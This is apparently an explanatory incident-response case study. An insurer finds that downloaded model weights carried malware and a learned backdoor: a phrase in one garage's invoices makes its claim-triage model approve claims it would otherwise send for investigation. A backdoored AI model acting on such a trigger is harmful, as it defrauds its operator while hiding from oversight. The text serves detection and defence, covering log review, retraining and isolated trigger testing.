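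Fine-tuning a model means loading it, so the hidden code ran on both machines. The company disconnects them, and its engineers use other computers to revoke every key and session that the two machines could reach. The live server has only the new weights, saved as safetensors, so it never ran the hidden code. The company checks it anyway, because an attacker could have used a key stolen from the training server to get into it.

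The company's network records go back only 30 days, so finding nothing in them doesn't rule out an attack in October. Its cloud storage provider keeps access logs for 90 days, and these show that on 3 October someone used the training server's key from an unknown address to copy 12,000 claim files. The company now has a data breach to report, and it wipes both machines once it has saved the evidence.

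The advisory doesn't mention a learned trigger, but the weights came from the same unknown person as the malware, so the company retires the model. It still has the 8,000 claims and uses them to train a replacement overnight from the original developer's weights. Staff sort new claims by hand until the replacement is ready.

At 500 claims a day, the old model made about 30,000 decisions in two months. The replacement gives a different result for 1,200 of them. Two clean models would also differ sometimes, so a backdoor probably didn't cause most of these differences, but at five minutes each, staff can review them all in 100 hours. They notice that 70 of the claims came from one garage, that the old model approved all 70, and that the invoices all contain the same odd phrase.

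On an isolated computer, the engineers add that phrase to claims that the old model had marked "investigate". The old model now approves nearly all of them, while the replacement's answers don't change. The company sends the phrase privately to the hub, stops payments to the garage, and calls a partner firm that has been using a copy of the old model since November.
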